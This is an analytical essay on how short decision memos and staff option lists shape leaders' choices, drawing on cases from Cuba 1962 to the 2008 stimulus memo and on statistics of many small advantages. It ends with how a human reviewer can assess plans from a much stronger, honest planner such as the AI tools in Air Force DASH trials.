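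In March 2026, during the war with Iran, NBC reported that military officials were showing Trump a daily video of about two minutes with the biggest and most successful strikes of the past 48 hours. The video was separate from the Daily Brief. The Daily Beast quoted one official as explaining that "we can't tell him every single thing that happens." That is true of any summary, but it doesn't explain why the officials chose successes. A viewer can't estimate failures from a video that shows only successes. According to Sereda's *Trump is shown videos of the biggest US strikes against Iran*, the officials also said that Trump got information from his advisers, foreign leaders and the news, so the harm depends on how much he learned about failures from those sources.

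### Military courses of action

Army staffs use a more formal procedure. They develop several courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses in a war game, compare them on criteria fixed beforehand, and recommend one to the commander. Each course must be feasible, acceptable and complete, and must differ significantly from the others. The staff often compare the courses in a table, scoring each one on each criterion, weighting the scores and adding them up. The Army's planning manual warns commanders not to rely on the table alone.

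One reason for caution is that staffs often score by rank, giving 1 to the best course, 2 to the next and so on, with the lowest total winning. Suppose there are five equally weighted criteria, and Course A beats Course B on three of them and loses to B on two. The staff then add Course C, which ranks last on the three criteria where A beats B, and between B and A on the other two.

| Courses compared | A | B | C |
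|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 8 | – |
| A, B and C | 9 | 8 | 13 |

A wins the two-way comparison, but B wins when C is included. Nobody would choose C, because B beats it on every criterion, but adding it pushes A from second place to third on two of them. A staff officer who prefers B can therefore help B win by adding a bad option. Scoring how much better one option is than another, as Morton did with the houses, avoids this problem, because adding an option doesn't change the others' scores as long as the scale stays the same.

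### Amazon's memos and decisions that can be undone

Jeff Bezos banned slide presentations from Amazon's senior meetings in 2004. In a 2018 letter to shareholders, he described the six-page prose memos that replaced them, which everyone reads silently at the start of the meeting. He wrote that a good memo may take a week or more to draft and rewrite. Unlike bullet points, prose makes the writer explain how the considerations connect. Reading the memo together helps because executives often arrive without having read it.

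Bezos also sorts decisions by whether the company can undo them. In his letter to shareholders published in 2016, he compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and said they need slow, careful deliberation. He called reversible decisions two-way doors and said individuals or small groups should make them quickly. He thought large organisations tend to use the slow process for both and become timid as a result. He added that companies that use the quick process for both probably go out of business before they get large, so we rarely see them.

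Whether a plan can be undone affects how much analysis it deserves. Suppose a plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining 30 and a 40 percent chance of losing 20, so it is worth 10 on average. If the plan can't be undone, a study that revealed the outcome beforehand would be worth 8, because it would avoid the loss of 20 in 40 percent of cases. If the company can cancel a failed plan and lose only 5 in total, the plan is worth 16 on average without a study, and the study is worth only 2.

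Reversibility can make one option better than another, but it doesn't fit neatly into a weighted sum because its value depends on how uncertain the plan is. In the example it is worth 6, but it would be worth nothing if the plan were certain to succeed. A memo that gives "reversible" a fixed weight will overrate it for safe plans and underrate it for uncertain ones. Its value also depends on whether anyone would actually cancel. Roosevelt could in principle have stopped the bomb project at each stage, but each approval followed from commitments he had already made.

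### Cuba, October 1962

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Much of the first day's discussion concerned air strikes of different sizes. The next day his adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote a memo that grouped the possible actions into four tracks:

- political pressure and a warning, then a military strike if the Soviets did not comply
- a military strike without warning
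- political pressure and a warning, then a naval blockade
- a full invasion

He noted that any of them could lead to another, and attached pages of unanswered questions.

By October 20 the choice had narrowed to an air strike or a blockade, and Sorensen gave four arguments for the blockade. An unannounced strike would look like Pearl Harbor. The military no longer believed a small, clean strike was possible, and a large one would probably lead to an invasion. A blockade left every other step available later and was the least likely to start a general war. His case rested on how the attack would look, the risk of escalation and the freedom to change course. A day later the Air Force told Kennedy that even a successful strike would probably leave some missiles intact. He announced the blockade on October 22.

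This case supports the claim that consequential decisions reduce to a few tradeoffs about as well as any case could. The president and his advisers had argued for days in much more detail, and the four points still described the choice fairly.

Even so, Kennedy and his advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons and several times as many troops as the CIA had estimated. Americans learned of the weapons for certain only decades later. An invasion would have been far more dangerous than the advisers thought. The missing information favoured the option Kennedy chose, so lacking it did no harm, but nothing in the memo would have warned him if it had favoured a different one. The settlement also included a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, which the headings of the four tracks did not mention.

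### Afghanistan, autumn 2009

In August 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, warned that the war could be lost without more troops. President Obama spent about three months reviewing the strategy. Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), which draws on interviews and internal documents, describes the options before him at a meeting on November 11.

| Additional troops | Purpose |
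|---|---|
| 85,000 | Counterinsurgency, protecting the population, across much of the country |
| 40,000 | Counterinsurgency in the most important areas |
| 30,000 to 35,000 | Nearly the same plan with fewer American troops |
| About 20,000 | Attacking terrorist networks and training Afghan forces |

By Woodward's account, Obama complained that this was really one option. Everyone agreed that the largest figure was unrealistic, the military leaders had dismissed the smallest, and the other two were variations on McChrystal's request. He chose to send 30,000 troops, more quickly than the military had planned, and to begin withdrawing in July 2011. To stop the mission from growing, he dictated a six-page document stating exactly what he was and wasn't approving.

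The options differed mainly in the number of soldiers, which drove the cost, the speed and the area they could protect. Karl Eikenberry, the US ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, warned in cables that November that the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, was not an adequate partner. Three of the four options depended heavily on Karzai's government, so its weakness counted against all three and hardly helped to choose between them, but it would have mattered a great deal in comparing them with a plan that relied on his government much less. Eikenberry asked for a wider study of the alternatives before Obama committed himself.

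### The stimulus memo, December 2008

As the financial crisis deepened, Obama's incoming economic team wrote him a 57-page memo, part of which dealt with the size of a package of tax cuts and spending to revive the economy. Christina Romer, who was about to chair his Council of Economic Advisers, had calculated that it would take $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion to close the output gap, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could produce.

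The journalist Scheiber published the earlier draft in *The Memo that Larry Summers Didn't Want Obama to See*, with an account of what happened to it. Lawrence Summers, Obama's chief economic adviser, dismissed the $1.8 trillion figure as impractical. Romer proposed $1.2 trillion as a compromise, alongside options of about $600 billion and $850 billion. Summers seemed to agree, then struck out the $1.2 trillion option less than a day before the memo was due. Like Romer, he thought a larger stimulus would be better, but he expected Congress to reject it and Obama's political advisers to conclude that he and Romer were naive. The final version left out the paragraph with the $1.8 trillion figure. Finance & Development (2013) reports that Obama saw four options, from $550 billion to $890 billion.

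At the December 16 meeting, Romer mentioned that she would prefer more than $1 trillion and Summers agreed that bigger would be better, but the discussion stayed on the two main options, about $600 billion and $850 billion. Congress passed a $787 billion package in February.

Summers had ruled out an option because he thought Congress was unlikely to pass it, but Obama was at least as able to judge that. Suppose the benefit of a stimulus is proportional to its size and a rejected bill achieves nothing. Then asking for $1.2 trillion is better than asking for $800 billion if the larger bill is more than two thirds as likely to pass. Congress might also have cut a larger request instead of rejecting it, which would strengthen the case for asking for more. Summers may well have been right that the larger bill had only a tiny chance, but Obama couldn't check that from the memo.

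Slate's *Why $1.8 Trillion Was Never on the Table* (2012) gives a reason to sympathise with him. The team was divided. Timothy Geithner at the Treasury and Peter Orszag at the budget office worried about alarming financial markets, and a huge figure might have discredited its supporters and hastened the turn to deficit reduction. Romer herself later said that a smaller package was probably the only politically viable one, though she thought a bigger one would have been better. Early forecasts had underestimated the recession.

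Politics was apparently not the only reason the memo gave for restraint. In Truthout's *Memo Sheds Light on Debate Surrounding US Stimulus*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the memo read nothing like the administration's later explanation for the size of the package. According to Lizza, who obtained the final version, it argued that the government could more easily add to a stimulus that proved too small than take back one that proved too large. But the smaller package was reversible only if Congress would agree to add more, and no second package of similar size followed.

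Leaving out the $1.8 trillion also meant that Obama could not see from the memo that $850 billion, its large option, was less than half of what Romer thought the economy needed. Scheiber accepts that Obama would never have proposed $1.8 trillion, but suggests that knowing the figure might have given him a greater sense of urgency.

### Why leaders see close choices

Obama remarked early in his presidency that problems reached his desk only if they were hard, because otherwise someone else would have solved them. Staff can reject a dominated option, or choose a very good plan over a poor one, without the president. The choices that reach the top are therefore an unusual sample of those an organisation makes, and a leader who finds that they all come down to one or two difficult tradeoffs has learned little about the rest.

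The choice between two options that look about equally good can still matter if the analysis is incomplete. Suppose a summary shows one plan ahead, and everything it leaves out (the remainder) could shift the comparison by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €3 million. We can then calculate the average loss from relying on the summary with the formula used earlier for the value of information.

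| Lead shown in the summary | Chance that the remainder reverses it | Average loss from ignoring the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 37% | €760,000 |
| €5 million | 5% | €60,000 |
| €10 million | 0.04% | €300 |

The same omissions cost over 2,000 times as much when one option leads by €1 million as when it leads by €10 million. So if leaders mostly see close choices, they see the ones that a short summary is least adequate for. When a memo shows a near tie, it makes sense to spend more effort on what the memo leaves out.

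Not every decision at the top is close, however. Some reach the leader because no one else has the authority to make them. Only Kennedy could order a blockade, even if the choice was obvious. Others reach the leader because departments disagree about the weights, as the two sides in Denver did about bullets. Each side may then see a large gap between the options, and choosing wrongly by either side's values may have serious consequences.

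### Where the options come from

Henry Kissinger, who ran the National Security Council staff under Richard Nixon, wrote in his memoirs that officials have a standard trick for leaving a president one real choice. They put it in the middle of the list, between unacceptable options such as nuclear war and surrender. Obama made a similar complaint about his Afghanistan options, although the military leaders insisted that they had offered a real range.

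The trick probably works even on people who aren't in a hurry. In an experiment published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and the participants split evenly. When other participants could also choose a third camera at about $470, 57 percent took the middle one and 22 percent the cheapest. Adding the third camera raised the middle one's share and more than halved the cheapest one's, so it changed how people ranked those two. We don't know how strongly this affects a president with expert advisers and months to think, but someone who wants 40,000 troops has an obvious reason to include an option for 85,000.

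Options can be limited without anyone intending it, because organisations propose what they already know how to do. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that this happened with the proposed air strike in the Cuban missile crisis. Some advisers wanted a small strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force drew on existing invasion plans, which also covered airfields and other targets, and proposed hundreds of sorties. This made the strike look like the start of a war and made the blockade, which the Navy was ready to carry out, more appealing.

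Matt Miller, who had worked in Bill Clinton's budget office, warned Obama about this kind of narrowing eight days before the stimulus meeting. In *Memo to Obama* (Miller 2008), he wrote that the range of options narrows before it reaches presidents, who often realise this too late. His example was Clinton's first economic plan.

A memo with three options and two attributes is weak evidence that the problem had only three serious options and two important attributes. It would be better evidence if the reader knew how many options the staff had considered, who had removed the others, and why.

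### How many options organisations consider

Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, spent decades studying decisions by companies, hospitals and public agencies. He interviewed executives who had taken part, reconstructed how each decision was made, and checked whether the organisation had adopted the plan and kept using it. In a 1999 article covering 356 decisions, he concluded that about half had failed by this standard.

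One of his earlier studies, published in 1993, looked at where the options came from. According to Chip and Dan Heath's book *Decisive* (2013), only 29 percent of the 168 decisions involved more than one option. In the rest, managers were deciding whether to do a single thing. The Heaths report that these yes-or-no decisions failed 52 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for decisions with at least two options. If both rates come from the same 168 decisions, the 32 percent is based on only about 49 cases, and the gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

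The extra options may not have caused the success, because an organisation that compares several plans may also have more time, more money or better managers. Nutt's measure also depends on whether people kept using a plan, so it counts a popular bad plan as a success and a good plan that managers abandoned as a failure. *Decisive* also describes a study in which the board of a German company later rated 83 of its own decisions. The board rated 40 percent of the decisions with two or more options as very good, but only 6 percent of the yes-or-no ones. Board members may rate decisions more generously when they remember debating them. Still, the two studies used different measures, and both found more success when there were more options.

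Many organisations therefore simplify decisions before anyone compares attributes. They turn a choice among, say, six plans into a yes-or-no question about one, which is easier to reduce to a few pros and cons because the other five are no longer being considered.

### Having advisers argue

One remedy is to prevent a single person from controlling the list. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents hear competing options directly from the officials who believe in them, in a debate organised by a neutral manager. The manager, who shouldn't also be an advocate, makes sure that nobody leaves out an unpopular option. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, influence and skill in argument, the president took part, and there was enough time.

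The stimulus memo failed several of these tests. Summers both managed the memo and had a view on what it should recommend. Romer had less experience in government, and according to Scheiber she protested but dropped the matter because she was reluctant to challenge him on politics. Orszag opposed the larger figure but later said that the president should see any option a senior member of the team wanted him to see, with its pros and cons. Following that rule would have added one paragraph to the 57-page memo.

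The intelligence directive contains a weaker version of the idea, telling analysts to bring significant disagreements to readers' attention. This depends on the agencies working together. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the CIA had stopped contributing to some joint assessments, although its intelligence still made up a large part of the Daily Brief (*Top U.S. spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, Japan Today). In a later Reuters report, two former officials and a current one said that some analysts avoid conclusions that conflict with the White House's views (*'Little lily pads': US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, The Straits Times). The CIA said it participates fully. If the officials are right, a president could receive a paper that contains no dissent because analysts were afraid to include any.

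Debate also has drawbacks. George acknowledged that it takes up the leader's time and that rivalry among advisers can get out of hand. The Afghanistan review, which had many of the features he wanted, took three months, and McChrystal's assessment and Eikenberry's cables reached newspapers. The leaked assessment made it harder for Obama to turn down his commander's request, so a debate that was supposed to widen his choice may also have narrowed it.

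In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that had to argue over a business case with groups that sought consensus. The arguing groups produced better recommendations, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. A leader who expects to rely on the same advisers for years might reasonably save full debates for decisions that are hard to undo, and settle the others with a short memo that gives each rejected option one line.

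## Recognizing a plan made of many small advantages

Sometimes a plan is clearly better than its rival because of hundreds of details that hardly matter individually, so there is no main reason to prefer it. A memo that gives each rejected option one line leaves no room to explain such a choice.

### A better plan without a main reason

Suppose an engineer shows the town two complete designs for its pipeline, Plan A and Plan B. They differ in 400 details, such as the depth of each trench and the order in which crews dig up the streets. The effect of each detail comes independently from a normal distribution with a mean of €10,000 in A's favour and a standard deviation of €100,000. A is better on about 216 of the 400 details, so whoever chose A's details had only a slight edge over chance.

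A's expected lead is 400 × 0.1 = 40, or €4 million. The variances of independent quantities add, so the lead has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. The expected lead is two standard deviations above zero, so A is the better plan about 98 percent of the time.

Suppose the engineer writes the usual summary, a list of the five largest differences. The five largest of 400 such draws average about 2.8 in size. The odds that a difference of size x favours A are e^(0.2x) to 1, or 1.75 to 1 when x is 2.8, so a typical list has three differences favouring A and two favouring B. Together, the five account for about 4 of the 40 on average. The table gives approximate averages for longer lists.

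| Largest differences listed | Net contribution to A's lead | Chance that the list favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 74% |
| 20 | 11 | 85% |
| 50 | 20 | 92% |
| 100 | 29 | 96% |
| 400 | 40 | 98% |

A reviewer who decided by the five largest differences would choose B about a quarter of the time, although B is better only 2 percent of the time. A list of 50 details would still explain only half the lead, and about 20 of the 50 would favor B.

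The earlier calculation of what a reviewer loses by relying on a summary assumed that the remainder was equally likely to favour either plan. That assumption fails here because the remainder favours A by 36 on average. A memo that lists three points against two makes the choice look like a near tie, so a reviewer could sensibly conclude that it hardly matters which plan the town picks.

The engineer could instead write a short summary that totals the details under eight headings of 50 each. A's expected lead under each heading would be 5, with a standard deviation of about 7, so A would usually lead on about six of the eight. The eight totals would add up to the whole lead. But a reviewer who asked why A was cheaper under one heading would get 50 small differences, 27 favoring A and 23 favoring B. The reviewer would have to trust the totals or check them, perhaps by examining a random sample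 of details.

### When five differences are enough

Another pair of plans could have the same lead and be easy to explain. Suppose the five largest differences are 30, 14, −9, 6 and −5, which add up to 36 for A. The other 395 have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so together they add about 4, give or take 2. The five largest differences therefore make up nine tenths of the lead, and the rest have almost no chance of reversing it.

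The two cases differ in the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly differences become rarer as they get larger. In a normal distribution they become rarer very fast, and a difference of more than five standard deviations turns up less than once in a million draws. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a difference exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail coefficient. If α is 3, differences above a given size are eight times as common as differences above twice that size, but if α is 1 they are only twice as common. A low α therefore means a fat tail, with more very large differences.

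If all the differences are gains and follow a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the top fraction p of them makes up p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. The table gives this share for the largest 5 in every 400.

| Tail coefficient α | Share of the total from the largest 5 in 400 |
|---|---|
| 1.15 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 5% |

If the sizes come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the share is about 4 percent. The formula describes a very large collection of gains, so in a single set of 400 the share can be far from these figures when α is close to 1.

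### Grinold's law

In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed a formula for the value of many small advantages in investing, which he called the fundamental law of active management. It applies to investors who try to beat a market index and measures their performance by the information ratio, the average return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that extra return.

For each bet, let f be the investor's forecast and r the outcome, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The investor's skill c is the correlation between them. If she stakes an amount proportional to f, she gains f × r. The average gain is c, and if f and r are normally distributed, its variance is 1 + c², which is close to 1 when c is small. Over N independent bets, the expected total is Nc and the standard deviation is about √N, so

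performance = Nc / √N = c × √N

The pipeline example follows the same formula, since 0.1 × √400 = 2. The table shows how many independent bets an investor needs at different skill levels to reach a performance of 2.

| Skill per bet | Share of even-money bets won | Independent bets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 400 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 10,000 |

Robeco's *Fundamental Law of Active Management shows way to higher information ratio* (2018) compares this to roulette. On a European wheel, a player who bets €1 on red on each of 100 spins and one who bets €100 on red on a single spin both lose €2.70 on average, but the standard deviation is about €10 for the first player and €100 for the second. The casino's edge is only €0.027 per euro bet, so it needs about 5,500 separate €1 bets before its expected profit is twice the standard deviation, and nobody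 could explain that profit by pointing to particular spins.

The word "independent" matters a great deal in this formula. An investor's skill may be higher in some months than others, and when it drops, all the bets made that month suffer together. *The generalized fundamental law of active management* gives a formula for this case, where m is the average skill and v is its standard deviation:

performance = m / √( (1 − m² − v²)/N + v² )

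| Number of bets | Skill always 0.1 | Skill averaging 0.1, standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,600 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

When skill varies, each extra bet helps less than the last, and performance can't exceed m/v, which is 2 in the last column. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends m/v as a more consistent estimate of performance than Grinold's formula. The CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, still teaches the original idea, in a version that also allows for constraints on the portfolio.

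Plans can have the same weakness. If the engineer's 400 judgments all rely on one soil survey, an error in it may shrink many of A's advantages at once. Suppose every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice in any one pair. The standard deviation of A's lead then rises from 20 to about 45, and the chance that A is better falls from 98 to about 81 percent. A short summary of such a plan should therefore name the assumptions that many details share, even if it can't usefully list the details.

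### Bing's experiments

Web companies can measure small improvements directly. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a changed version of its product and compares them with users of the old version. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

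Most changes did almost nothing. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063 percent, and the middle half spanned only 0.036 percentage points, compared with about 0.085 for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. But the largest gain was 1.5 percent, about 24 standard deviations above the average. People in the business valued a gain of 1 percent at hundreds of millions of dollars. After allowing for measurement error, Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail coefficient of 1.15, and their estimates for three other short-run measures ranged from 0.84 to 1.32.

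*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020) presents the researchers' theory. The marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper as finding that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the historical gains. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), by the same researchers, also cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

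The estimated tail coefficients were about 4 for two measures of how much people used Bing in the long run, which its engineers considered more important. This could mean that long-run improvement comes from many small gains. But the measured effects varied no more than measurement error alone would produce, so the tests provide very little information about the size of the true effects.

The tail also affects how hard it is to find the advantages. A test with n users has a standard error proportional to 1/√n. If a company adopts only ideas that score several standard errors above zero, it will find those whose true gain is above some multiple of 1/√n. In a Pareto tail with exponent α, their total value is proportional to n^((α − 1)/2). Testing each idea on four times as many users therefore raises the value found by only 11 percent when α is 1.15, but multiplies it by eight when α is 4.

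Azevedo and colleagues therefore recommend many small tests when α is below 3 and a few large ones when it is above 3. They estimated that a Bing test with 1 million users would capture 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million. A reviewer's staff could use rough tests to confirm a plan that depends on a few large gains, but might be unable to confirm any single advantage of a plan made of many small ones.

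In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Kohavi and Thomke write that most progress comes from "hundreds or thousands of minor improvements". They report that Bing made dozens of changes a month, which together raised revenue per search by 10 to 25 percent a year. But many of their examples are minor only in the work they took. In 2012, Bing changed the way it displayed advertising headlines. The change took a few days to program and raised revenue by 12 percent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States, which is about as much as a whole year of ordinary improvements at the low end of their range. They don't say how the yearly gains divide among the changes, so a few changes may have produced most of the gain.

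Bing's managers gave the headline idea low priority, and it waited more than six months for a test. A memo written before the test would probably have left it out. Even when a few advantages account for most of a plan's lead, people may not be able to name them until someone has measured all of the plan's advantages.

The researchers warn against applying their results to newer products or to quite different areas, such as anti-poverty programmes. They chose similar kinds of changes to one mature product and removed tests with signs of technical faults. The Bing data are good evidence that gains can be very concentrated, but they can't show how often this happens in large public or business plans.

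### When small gains are only luck

A plan may also seem to have many small advantages that it doesn't have. *The inequality of A/B testing* describes a typical conversation in which a marketing team reports that it ran 100 tests and adopted 23 changes that together raised sales by 28 percent, and an executive asks why sales are slightly down on last year.

Suppose a company tests 400 changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. About 200 will look like improvements, with an average measured gain of 0.8. If the company adopts those 200 and adds up their measured gains, it will get a total of about 160, but the true gain is zero. The mistake comes from using the same measurements to choose the changes and to add up their benefits. Testing all the adopted changes together on new data would reveal the mistake.

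The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average of earlier results, just as a forecaster with little data shrinks uncertain weights. Azevedo and colleagues show that the right amount of shrinkage changes when gains have fat tails, meaning that most ideas do almost nothing and a few do a great deal. A small measured gain is then probably luck, and a very large one is probably real. On their estimates for Bing, if adopting a change costs as much as a 0.01 percent gain is worth, the company should adopt only changes that score at least 2.4 standard errors above zero. If adoption is free, the threshold falls to 0.47 standard errors.

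A reviewer has some reason to be more suspicious of a plan whose claimed lead comes from many small gains than of one whose lead comes from a few large ones. If the planner chose the details using the same estimates it reports, picking the details that looked best will have inflated the total, and the inflation grows with the number of details.

### Many predictors or a few

Economists have a similar dispute about forecasting. A researcher predicting economic growth can choose among hundreds of variables. A sparse model uses a handful of them, and a dense model gives small weights to many. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, compared the two in macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance. Their method gave each variable some probability of having no effect, shrank any effects that remained, and used the data to revise both the probabilities and the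 amount of shrinking.

The data usually did not single out one sparse model, and the probability was spread over a wide set of models that often included many predictors. In an earlier version of the paper, Giannone and colleagues reported that a clearer pattern of sparsity appeared only if they strongly favoured very small models before looking at the data. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, they concluded that economic data are usually not informative enough to justify picking a handful of predictors.

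A forecast that works best with many small weights doesn't prove that many small causes drive the economy. Suppose only one of ten nearly identical measures of business activity predicts growth, but we can't tell which from the data. Each measure then has about a 10 percent chance of being the right one, so the best forecast gives a little weight to all ten. Whether one measure matters or many do, a summary that named one as the key driver would claim more than the evidence supports.

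The economists Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied that the apparent amount of sparsity changed when they assumed a different distribution for the predictors' effects. Their criticism makes it harder to say whether economic data are sparse or dense, and it doesn't help forecasters choose the right few predictors. Those who report only a few may have chosen a small model because it is easier to explain.

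### Thousands of parameters for one market

A more heated dispute concerns whether very large models can predict the stock market. Statistics textbooks advise using no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) than necessary. In a 2022 set of slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou rejected the idea that large models must therefore forecast badly. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), they proved, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They also reported that complex models predicted the US market better. The working-paper version attributed much of the gain to predicting recessions.

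Their method turns a few predictors into thousands of new variables by applying randomly chosen nonlinear functions. It can then fit weights for all of them to as little as 12 months of returns. With so many weights and so few months, countless sets of weights fit the past returns exactly, and a small penalty on large weights determines which set the method uses. If the method works for the reason they give, its forecast combines thousands of small contributions and has no short explanation.

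*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) argues that a market forecast built from thousands of variables can have a very short explanation. When a model has far more variables than the 12 months of returns it is fitted to, its forecast becomes a weighted average of those returns, with more weight on months when the variables were similar to today's. Suppose only the last three months get any weight, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the market returned 2, 1 and −1 percent in them. The forecast is then 1.1 percent, and we can calculate it without looking at the model's thousands of coefficients.

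Nagel shows that this is essentially a momentum strategy, which bets that recent returns will continue and bets less when the predictors are volatile. Such a strategy happened to do well in the past, but when he applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, it still bet on momentum and performed poorly. So a model's number of parameters is a poor guide to how many reasons lie behind its forecast. Before accepting that a plan is too complicated to summarise, a reviewer could check whether a simple rule would have produced nearly the same plan.

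At least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025). Kelly and Malamud replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025, last revised in November) that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or evidence. The theory could be right even if Nagel is right about this strategy, because a theorem about complex models doesn't depend on why one of them made money. But his test with artificial data is a serious objection to treating the strategy's past profits as evidence that it combined many weak signals.

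The dispute remains open, and Grinold's law suggests why market data may not settle it soon. Someone who forecasts one market once a month makes only 12 bets a year. With a true skill of 0.05, they would need 1,600 independent bets, or about 133 years of returns, to reach a performance of 2. An investor with the same skill who made 100 independent bets a month, by forecasting many separate stocks, would need 16 months.

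## Reviewing plans from a much stronger planner

A reviewer with enough time could check most of the plans described so far, for example by redoing the council's swaps or the ranking of the waste sites. A much stronger planner may propose plans that no reviewer could work through, however long they had. If that planner follows its instructions and isn't trying to mislead anyone, whether a short summary is still enough depends on why it was enough before, and some of those reasons hold up much better than others.

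### Which reasons for fewness survive

An attribute drops out of a comparison when the options barely differ on it, no matter who found them. But a stronger planner will propose options nobody had thought of, and these may differ on an attribute the reviewer has stopped checking, as the covered tanks did on road closures. The reviewer can guard against this by turning dropped attributes into limits, for example by asking only for designs that close roads for six months or less. A planner that can find many good designs can probably meet such a limit with little loss. So this reason for expecting only a few tradeoffs still holds if someone writes the limits down.

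Correlated attributes give weaker support. A strong planner discards the bad options, and the weights matter more once those are gone, as in the example of the eight cars. How much more they matter depends on the shape of the frontier. If the planner finds a design that is nearly the best on both cost and clean water, McClelland's figures for a weak tradeoff apply, and equal weights lose at most 8 percent. If it makes the cheapest design cheaper and the cleanest one cleaner without finding a good compromise, equal weights can lose almost half.

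Noncompensatory weights, where one attribute outweighs all the later ones together, depend partly on the reviewer's values, which a better planner doesn't change. They also depend on how much the options differ on each attribute. Repository cost decided the ranking of the waste sites only because the sites differed so much in cost. If a planner found cheaper designs for the expensive sites and cut the cost differences to a fiftieth, the largest difference would be $109 million, only about twice the difference in the value of expected deaths. Cost might then no longer settle the choice, even though the managers put the same dollar value on a life as before.

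Scarce data gives a much stronger planner little reason to limit itself to a few cues. In the earlier example of building delays, an extra cue was worth using once the number of past projects exceeded 1 divided by the square of the cue's weight. If the weights halve from one cue to the next, starting at 0.5, two cues are worth using with 25 past projects and six with 10,000. If the weights fall more slowly, as 0.5 divided by the cue's rank, two are worth using with 25 projects and 49 with 10,000. A planner with far more data may need only a few more cues or a great many, depending on how quickly the weights fall. The reviewer may still have very little data about how often this particular planner is right.

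The planner may send up everything it finds, which leaves the reviewer to do the narrowing that staff usually do. If it instead chooses three options itself, the reviewer needs some way to find out what it rejected. Obama could have asked Romer about the missing $1.2 trillion option, but a reviewer whose only source is the planner has no one else to ask.

Limited attention is just as good a reason to want a short summary when the planner is much stronger, because the reviewer's attention hasn't changed. But it was never evidence that what the summary omits is unimportant. The difference between what the two can consider also grows, because a stronger planner can study every attribute with little effort while the reviewer still has one afternoon.

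### Hundreds of options for every problem

In 2025 the US Air Force ran trials called DASH, in which software and human staff planned responses to simulated combat problems. In the second trial, human staff came up with three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and AI tools came up with ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, puts the AI's output at 30 times that of human-only teams. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent a minute on each solution would need about five hours to review one problem.

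The third trial measured quality as well. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's recommendations were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 percent for the humans, who took about 19 minutes. This comparison favors the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more cautiously that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans. The simulation also couldn't fully model weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. The figures measure how many options were usable, but not whether commanders chose better ones.

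Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, described in Henley's article a process in which machines explore many courses of action and commanders carry out only some. After the second trial, he had said he wanted the machines to show each course of action's "risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss, among others", as quoted in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He still named three attributes, although the number of options had gone up a hundredfold.

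A larger set of options usually has a larger frontier. If options get random, independent scores on each attribute, we can calculate the average number that will be undominated.

| Options found | On the frontier, 2 attributes | On the frontier, 3 attributes | On the frontier, 5 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 6.3 | 21 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 49 | 426 |

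When 300 random options have five attributes, removing the dominated ones still leaves 84. Real options aren't random, and a planner that improves one design step by step may produce many near-copies. But the table shows why removing dominated options can't replace the staff by itself.

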